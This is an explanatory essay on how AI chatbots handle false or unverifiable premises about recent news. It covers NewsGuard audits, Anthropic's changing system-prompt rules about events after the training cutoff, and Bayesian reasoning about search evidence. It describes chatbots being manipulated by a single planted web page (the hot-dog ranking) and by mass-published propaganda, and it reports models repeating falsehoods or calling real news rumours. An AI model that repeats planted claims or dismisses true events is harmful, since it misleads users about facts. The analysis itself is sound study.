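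The leading prompts most resemble the minister question. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*, a secondary report on a NewsGuard audit of Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, gives error rates of about 10% for neutral prompts, 60% for leading ones and 80% for malicious ones. These figures describe one chatbot, but they suggest that a combined error rate hides large differences between types of prompt. A third of NewsGuard's prompts are written as if by a user who wants to spread the falsehood, and a refusal may be the best reply to those.

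The chatbots in NPR's test did better than those in most of these editions, perhaps partly because some of the test's stories were months old. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and models begin to cite reliable reports and debunkings as these appear.

### What a test of false claims leaves out

Both audits used only false claims, so, like MultiHoax, they can't measure how often chatbots wrongly reject true ones. They also can't show whether web search has made wrongful rejection less common.

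They also leave out the main benefit of search. Suppose that in 2024 chatbots also declined to answer 31% of questions about true news, and that in 2025 they searched and answered all of those correctly. Flagging a true premise carries a penalty of 4 on the invented scale, so search would reduce the average penalty by 1.24 per true premise. If nine in ten premises are true, that is a reduction of about 1.12 per question, compared with an increase of about 0.14 from the extra falsehoods. NewsGuard measured only the increase, and the reduction is hypothetical because nobody asked the chatbots about true claims.

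Besides asking why Ukraine bombed the monastery, auditors could ask why Russia shelled it, which has a true premise about the same event. Adding this question would expose a chatbot that rejects every premise, though it wouldn't make a full matched-pair test, because the chatbot could find extensive reporting on both versions.

### A hot-dog title from one web page

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could mislead chatbots that search the web. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It ranked him first and cited a recent contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact. According to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack'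 the leading AI chatbots* (2026), Claude wasn't fooled.

The tools correctly decided to search and found a current page on the right subject, but they did not account for who had written it or whether anyone else had reported the contest. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed almost no searches for the topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate. Researchers call such a gap in reliable online information a data void. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) describes how propagandists exploit these gaps.

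Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos, then wrote a page saying she had won a later contest, but the AI still named Germain as champion. He suspects that other pages had strengthened his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. If he is right, repetition of the claim influenced the tools even when the page repeating it said it was false.

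Reporters will cover a cabinet minister's resignation, but for the first half hour, a chatbot asked to explain what happened may find only one page about it.

### What confirmation and contradiction are worth

A page is evidence for a premise only to the extent that a search would be less likely to find the page if the premise were false. Germain could have written that he had won even if he hadn't, so his page was almost worthless as evidence. The minister's resignation letter on the government's website is much better evidence, because few people could put a fake one there.

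Extra pages help only if they are independent. Suppose the odds that a minister resigned are 1 to 4, and a newspaper report is ten times as likely to appear if she resigned as if she didn't. One report raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.71. A second report from a reporter who checked separately raises it to about 0.96. If the second page is instead a copy of the first report, the probability stays at about 0.71.

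NewsGuard reports that the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or more than 17,000 articles per claim. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated the network's story that a Moldovan politician had compared his people to a flock of sheep, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*.

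Evidence used to contradict a claim has to be about the right time. If a user asks why the minister resigned this morning, a report of her chairing a cabinet meeting this afternoon is strong evidence that she didn't. An undated page listing her as minister is not strong evidence, and neither is an interview from yesterday. A chatbot that contradicts a claim does best when it also explains where the claim came from, as Gemini did when it traced the monastery story to a Russian disinformation campaign.

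A model can find the right material and still misread its date or source. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in August 2026 that Grok had mistaken a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said the same clip showed a building fire in Tel Aviv in October 2024. A model can also misread the pages it cites. NPR describes a study in which the cited pages did not support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, though only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated.

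### How much silence counts against an event

A search often finds neither a report of the event nor anything that contradicts it. If the event happened, the search had some chance *s* of finding a report. If the search never finds reports of events that didn't happen, an empty result multiplies the odds that the event happened by 1 − *s*, just as a missing memory multiplied them by 1 − *r*.

The table starts from the earlier probability of 0.90 for the October resignation. The values of *s* are invented. The replies follow the original thresholds, except that a conditional answer replaces a plain one because the model would be guessing the reason.

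| Time since the supposed resignation | *s* | Probability that she resigned, given no report | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.05 | 0.90 | Conditional answer |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.82 | Conditional answer |
| 6 hours | 0.90 | 0.47 | Conditional answer |
| 1 day | 0.98 | 0.15 | Flag only |
| 1 week | 0.995 | 0.04 | Reject |

In the first hour after a minister is supposed to have left office, a search that finds no report of it is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. A week later, it would be very strange if no newspaper had mentioned the departure. For a village councillor, or a minister in a country whose news the search engine covers badly, *s* might stay low for weeks.

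The quality of the search also limits *s*. If the software finds an existing report only 90% of the time, *s* can't exceed 0.90, and the probability stays at 0.47 or higher however long ago she supposedly resigned. A second search with different words would lower the probability to about 0.08 if its failures were independent of the first search's, but they rarely are. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that it is almost always worth asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again.

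The dates of the search results help a model estimate *s*. If a search for the minister's name returns articles from this morning and none mentions a resignation, that is some evidence that the minister hasn't resigned. If the newest result is from June, the search has added nothing to what the model already knew. If the user gives no date, finding no mention of a resignation is evidence only against older resignations, just as having no memory of one is.

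Confirmation found soon after an event is also weak evidence. In June 2025, the false claim chatbots repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the war with Israel. NewsGuard used it to show how vulnerable chatbots are to false information about fast-moving events.

### When to flag after searching

The model should still flag the premise when the search fails, when it finds nothing in the first hours after the supposed event, or when the only support is one weak page and its copies. If reliable sources disagree, as when two newspapers report a resignation that the government denies, the model should attribute each claim to its source and leave the question open.

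Sometimes a search confirms the premise of a question but doesn't answer it. If a user asks why a minister resigned, and every news site reports the resignation but none gives a reason, the model should say "She resigned this morning, but I found no stated reason." This is more useful than doubting the whole premise.

After a search, the training cutoff no longer explains what the model doesn't know. The user needs to know what the search covered:

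> "I searched just now and found no report that the minister has resigned. The newest article I found about her is from last night. If she resigned this morning, the reports may not have reached the sites I can search. The ministry's website or a live news page is the best place to check."

If the resignation turned out to be a hoax, NewsGuard would probably score this reply as a non-response, which would count towards the broader fail rate.

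## What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and keeps old versions online with their dates, so anyone can see what it told each model to do about events after the training cutoff. It has rewritten these instructions several times since 2024. Most of the changes concern how Claude can avoid denying a real event without confirming a false one.

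### Two years of instructions

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* in August 2024 that Anthropic had begun publishing its prompts, the first of which were all dated 12 July 2024. The table shows how the instructions in Anthropic's archive changed after that. Its last row comes from Anthropic's page for Fable 5.1.

| Date of prompt | Model | Instruction about events after the cutoff |
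|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answer as a highly informed person at the cutoff would |
| 9 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Never call such events unverified or rumours; just give the cutoff date |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Never even imply that they are unverified or inaccurate; discuss them without confirming or denying them |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tell the user that it can't know either way |
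| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Tell the user that it can't know, and neither agree with nor deny claims about such events |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Tell the user that it often can't know, avoid agreeing or denying, and suggest turning on web search |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that it can't verify without search |

Anthropic kept the "highly informed individual" in all of these versions and added the other instructions to it.

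The rule for Fable 5.1 dates back to at least October 2024, when Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to discuss recent events "without ever confirming or denying that the events occurred". The phrase "can't know either way" comes from the same prompt, which gives it as the reason Claude must not call an event unverified. In February 2025 Anthropic kept that explanation but dropped the ban on calling events unverified.

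Older models can keep older instructions. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), the Chinese edition of the Opus 3 system prompt page, has an entry dated 29 May 2026 that still contains only the "highly informed individual" rule. Opus 3's knowledge ends in August 2023, so by the date of that entry the rule had to cover nearly three years of news.

The 2024 prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give the cutoff date in the first few lines, while newer prompts put the whole passage near the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the Fable 5.1 prompt gives today's date only once, a few lines from the end, and that this makes sense for caching. A service can reuse its processing of a prompt up to the first word that changes, so putting the date near the end saves work.

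### What would an informed person in June reply?

The "highly informed individual" is a good starting point. If a political journalist in June 2026 got a call from someone in November asking why the minister resigned, she would realize that the caller had lived through five months that she hadn't. She might give something close to a conditional answer, such as "I hadn't heard that, but she has been fighting the budget cuts, so I'd guess it was over those."

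But the model has to work all of this out from the date. A journalist who forgot that the caller was calling from a later date would reply that the minister hadn't resigned. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a date in the prompt barely affects a model's verb tenses, which suggests that a model could make the same mistake.

Anthropic added the ban on "unverified" and "rumours" within two months, which suggests that the comparison hadn't been enough. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) likens system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did the foolish thing they warn against. If this is right, Claude had probably been telling users that real news was a rumour.

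### Casting doubt and vouching

"Unverified" describes the state of the evidence, which a model without search doesn't know. By November, ten newspapers may have verified the resignation. A user who has read one of them may start to doubt the story if the model calls it unverified, even though the model hasn't strictly denied it. ChatGPT's remark about "social media misinformation" in its reply about Maduro would have broken this rule.

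The ban on calling events rumours doesn't stop Claude from accepting a false premise. Suppose a model follows the September 2024 instruction by giving its cutoff date and then adds that the minister resigned over the budget. Its answer complies with the ban even though it confirms a rumour.

In October 2024 Anthropic tried to prevent this by telling Claude not to confirm events either. But in the same passage it allowed Claude to discuss an event "as presented" without repeating its cutoff date. A model could then reply, "Her resignation will make the budget harder to pass. Do you think the deputy will take over?" Both sentences take her resignation for granted without asserting it, which is a form of accommodation without comment.

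The February 2025 instruction, which requires Claude to say that it can't know, protects better against endorsing a rumour because the user learns that the model hasn't checked. But the instruction alone doesn't stop the model from adding that there are no verified reports.

| Sample reply about the minister | Casts doubt on a real resignation? | Vouches for a false one? |
|---|---|---|
| "That appears to be an unverified rumour." | Yes | No |
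| "Her resignation will make the budget harder to pass." | No | Yes |
| "I can't know either way, but no credible source has reported it." | Yes | No |
| "My information ends in June, so I can't know either way." | No | No |

### A reply that satisfies both rules

One reply can avoid both problems and still help the user:

> "My information ends in June 2026, so I wouldn't have heard about a resignation since then. The minister was publicly opposing the budget cuts in June, so if she has resigned, that dispute may well be the reason. A current news report will be more reliable than my guess."

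The model gives its training cutoff as the reason it lacks information and doesn't comment on the quality of the news. It writes "a resignation" because "her resignation" would presuppose that she resigned.

"I can't verify that she has resigned" is riskier because a hurried user might take it to mean that the news is unverified, although it is a true statement about the model. Mentioning the cutoff first makes the difference clear. "I can neither confirm nor deny that" would be worse, since people associate it with officials hiding something. If the user asks why the minister took a bribe, those words could sound like a hint that she did. Claude can follow Anthropic's rule without repeating its wording.

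The sample reply would still have broken the October 2024 instruction not to speculate about current events. To follow it, the model would have to leave out its guess about the budget. Anthropic is less strict with Fable 5.1. It tells the model to admit that it doesn't know a fact, rather than guess, when it has "no real basis" for one. A public dispute in June is some basis, so the model can guess at the reason if it labels the guess as one. The same prompt forbids speculating about people's motives unless the user specifically asks, as this user does.

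Anthropic also wants caveats to be short. In one prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, it limited them to one sentence per response. The first sentence of the sample reply would fit that limit.

### An instruction that pulled the other way

Other instructions in a prompt can undermine what it says about the cutoff. In May 2025 Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4 that a user's message might contain "a false statement or presupposition", which the model should check if uncertain. By 31 July Anthropic had added an instruction to point out errors or a lack of evidence in claims that are dubious, incorrect or "unverifiable".

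Without search, Claude can't verify a claim that a minister resigned after its cutoff. Under the July instruction, Claude should point out the lack of evidence, which is the kind of insinuation Anthropic had banned in 2024. Under the passage about the cutoff, in the same prompt, Claude should neither agree nor deny. Anthropic was presumably trying to stop Claude from flattering people who hold odd theories and wasn't thinking of news about ministers. But Claude has to decide which instruction applies, and surprising real news can look a lot like an odd theory.

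When Vu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check a question's premise before answering, it became much worse at questions with true premises. GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4, which may have coped better. The Opus 4.5 prompt of November 2025 contains neither of the two instructions.

A smaller problem lasted from May 2025 to January 2026, when the passage in the prompts covered events "that occurred after this cutoff date". Read literally, this applies only if the event happened, and the model can't tell whether it did. In February 2026 Anthropic changed the wording to "occurred or might have occurred", restoring the caution of its 2024 prompts.

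### Premises that the rule doesn't fit

Anthropic's "neither confirm nor deny" rule for Fable 5.1 covers only claims about the time after June 2026 that the model can't verify without search, such as an October resignation. Claude can still correct a user who asks about a minister's resignation in 2019 if the minister actually died in office that year. It can also reject an impossible date, such as 31 September 2026, because it can check that without a search.

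The rule works less well for absurd claims. If a user asks why the minister moved her office to the Moon in October, after the cutoff, Claude strictly speaking can't check the claim offline, so a model that followed the rule to the letter would reply that it can't know either way. That reply would be silly, and for a harmful claim, such as that a new vaccine contains microchips, it would be irresponsible. Anthropic could avoid this by basing the rule on whether the claim could realistically have become true since the cutoff, instead of whether the model can verify it.

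Questions without a date, such as "Why did the minister resign?", are easier to handle because Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to admit its ignorance about events that "may post-date the cutoff".

The Fable 5.1 passage gives less guidance on events before the cutoff that the model has no record of. Anthropic tells the model to say when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true. But if the model recalls no resignation in March 2024, the instruction doesn't specify how strongly that suggests there wasn't one. Anthropic once gave a separate rule for the last weeks before the cutoff. In a prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5 with a cutoff at the start of December 2024, it used Donald Trump's election and that year's World Series as examples of events "very close" to the cutoff, and told Claude to answer but warn that its information might be limited. This fits the evidence that training data contains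 little text about recent events.

### Supplying the missing fact

The other remedy is to put the event in the prompt. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it told Claude Sonnet 4 that Trump had won the 2024 election and taken office on 20 January 2025. Both events happened before the model's cutoff at the end of January, so its training data may have included some text about them. But the model had also learned from years of text in which someone else was president, and the prompt could make clear who was president now.

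The same election notice is in the February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, whose reliable knowledge extends to May 2025. Anthropic had left it out of the November 2025 prompt for Opus 4.5, which has the same cutoff. Anthropic doesn't explain why it brought the notice back. Perhaps the newer model sometimes got the president wrong.

The notice about the export controls covers events that the model can't have learned about in training. Willison (2026) quoted it from the Claude Opus 5 prompt on 9 August and thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers. In the 9 November version, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic also tells Claude to look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website.

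Near the end of the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without search. This is consistent with the notice about the June suspension, because Claude can use the notice to verify the suspension without a search. The instruction still applies to anything the notice leaves out, such as whether the government imposed new controls in August.

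Even a good notice answers only some of the questions people will ask. Claude can use this one to explain that Anthropic suspended the models to comply with export controls, but not why Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep out foreign nationals, and that it suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

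Notices also go out of date. The export-control notice gives exact dates and warns that things may have changed since. A neighbouring passage, which explains that the service sometimes redirects questions meant for a Fable model to Opus 5, is less careful. It adds that users may be confused because "it's very recent!" Anthropic used those words on 30 October and again on 9 November without saying when the redirecting began. If the passage stays in place for a year, Claude will have no way to tell that the redirecting is no longer recent.

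Anthropic has made a more serious version of this mistake and corrected it. Its November 2025 prompt for Opus 4.5 listed its products and added, "There are no other Anthropic products." This told the model to make the closed-world assumption about a list that would soon be incomplete. Anthropic added Cowork to the list in January 2026. Before that edit, Claude might have told a user who asked about the newly launched Cowork that it didn't exist. In the same edit, Anthropic replaced the sentence with a statement that Claude doesn't know other details about the products, because "these may have changed since this prompt was last edited".

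### When the prompt gives the wrong cutoff

All of these instructions depend on the cutoff date in the prompt, and a wrong date can do more harm than none. Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2026, but its developer mistakenly writes December 2026 in the prompt. In January 2027, a user asks why the minister resigned in October. The model has no record of the resignation and, based on the date in the prompt, estimates a 99% chance that it would have one if she had resigned. With the figures from the decision analysis, it would put the probability that she resigned at 0.08 and reject the premise. The correct figure is 0.90, because the training data contains nothing from October.

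A cutoff date that is too early does less damage than one that is too late. If the developer writes January 2026, the model may hedge about a resignation in March that its training data covers well. On the invented scale, a needless conditional answer has a penalty of 1 and a wrongful rejection has a penalty of 10, so a developer who is unsure should give the earlier date. Anthropic has done something like this since Claude Sonnet 4, by giving its models the date after which they can't answer reliably rather than just the date when their training data ends.

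Anthropic's archive also shows how easily dates can get mixed up. The entry for Claude Haiku 3.5 has one prompt for text and another for text with images. The first gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and the second gives it as the start of December. The entry is dated 22 October 2024, but the second prompt mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so Anthropic must have written that part later. With the July cutoff, Claude shouldn't answer with certainty about the November election, while with the December cutoff it should give the result and mention that its information may be limited.

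Two different cutoffs in one conversation can also both be correct. A user might start with Opus 5, read that its information ends in May, and then switch to Fable 5.1, whose information ends in June. Anthropic tells both models in their prompts that earlier messages with a different cutoff may be accurate. Without this instruction, the model might adopt the other model's cutoff as its own or wrongly correct a statement that was true of the other model.

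### Do the instructions work?

The prompts show how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but not how often Claude does so. They are also incomplete. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code or Cowork. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a feature that the published prompt doesn't mention, the model replied that the service adds more instructions, including some on web search. A model's description of its own prompt isn't entirely reliable, but Fable 5.1 had described rules for ending a conversation that Willison couldn't find in the published text.

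The missing search instructions matter because searching is the best response to most questions about recent events. The published prompts give some idea of the policy. In its April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to use an available tool before asking the user to look something up, and to search again if the first results are off target. If Claude did this reliably, it would seldom need to say it "can't know either way" while search was on.

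Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 5 provides evidence that system prompts can change Claude's behaviour. The evaluation compared the model on claude.ai with the same model on the API without a system prompt. The safety instructions on claude.ai improved its handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations. But refusing harmful requests is a different skill from staying neutral about a resignation that may have happened after the cutoff, so the result is weak evidence that the passage about the cutoff works.

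The results from *AbstentionBench* and Moon's experiment are more encouraging. In both studies, models responded to instructions that described abstention in words, as Anthropic's passage does. But neither study tested whether such instructions stop a model from denying real news.

According to Marcus, Claude was one of the services that didn't mishandle the Maduro question. The reason may have been the prompt, a successful search or the way Anthropic trained the model, and one question isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

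Researchers could test whether the passage prevents denials by running matched pairs, with the same model answering each question with and without the passage. They could also give that model the wording from different years to find out whether the ban on "unverified" prevents more denials than "neither confirm nor deny". Most of the preparation is already done, because Willison maintains a public collection of Anthropic's published prompts, arranged by date so that anyone can compare two versions line by line.
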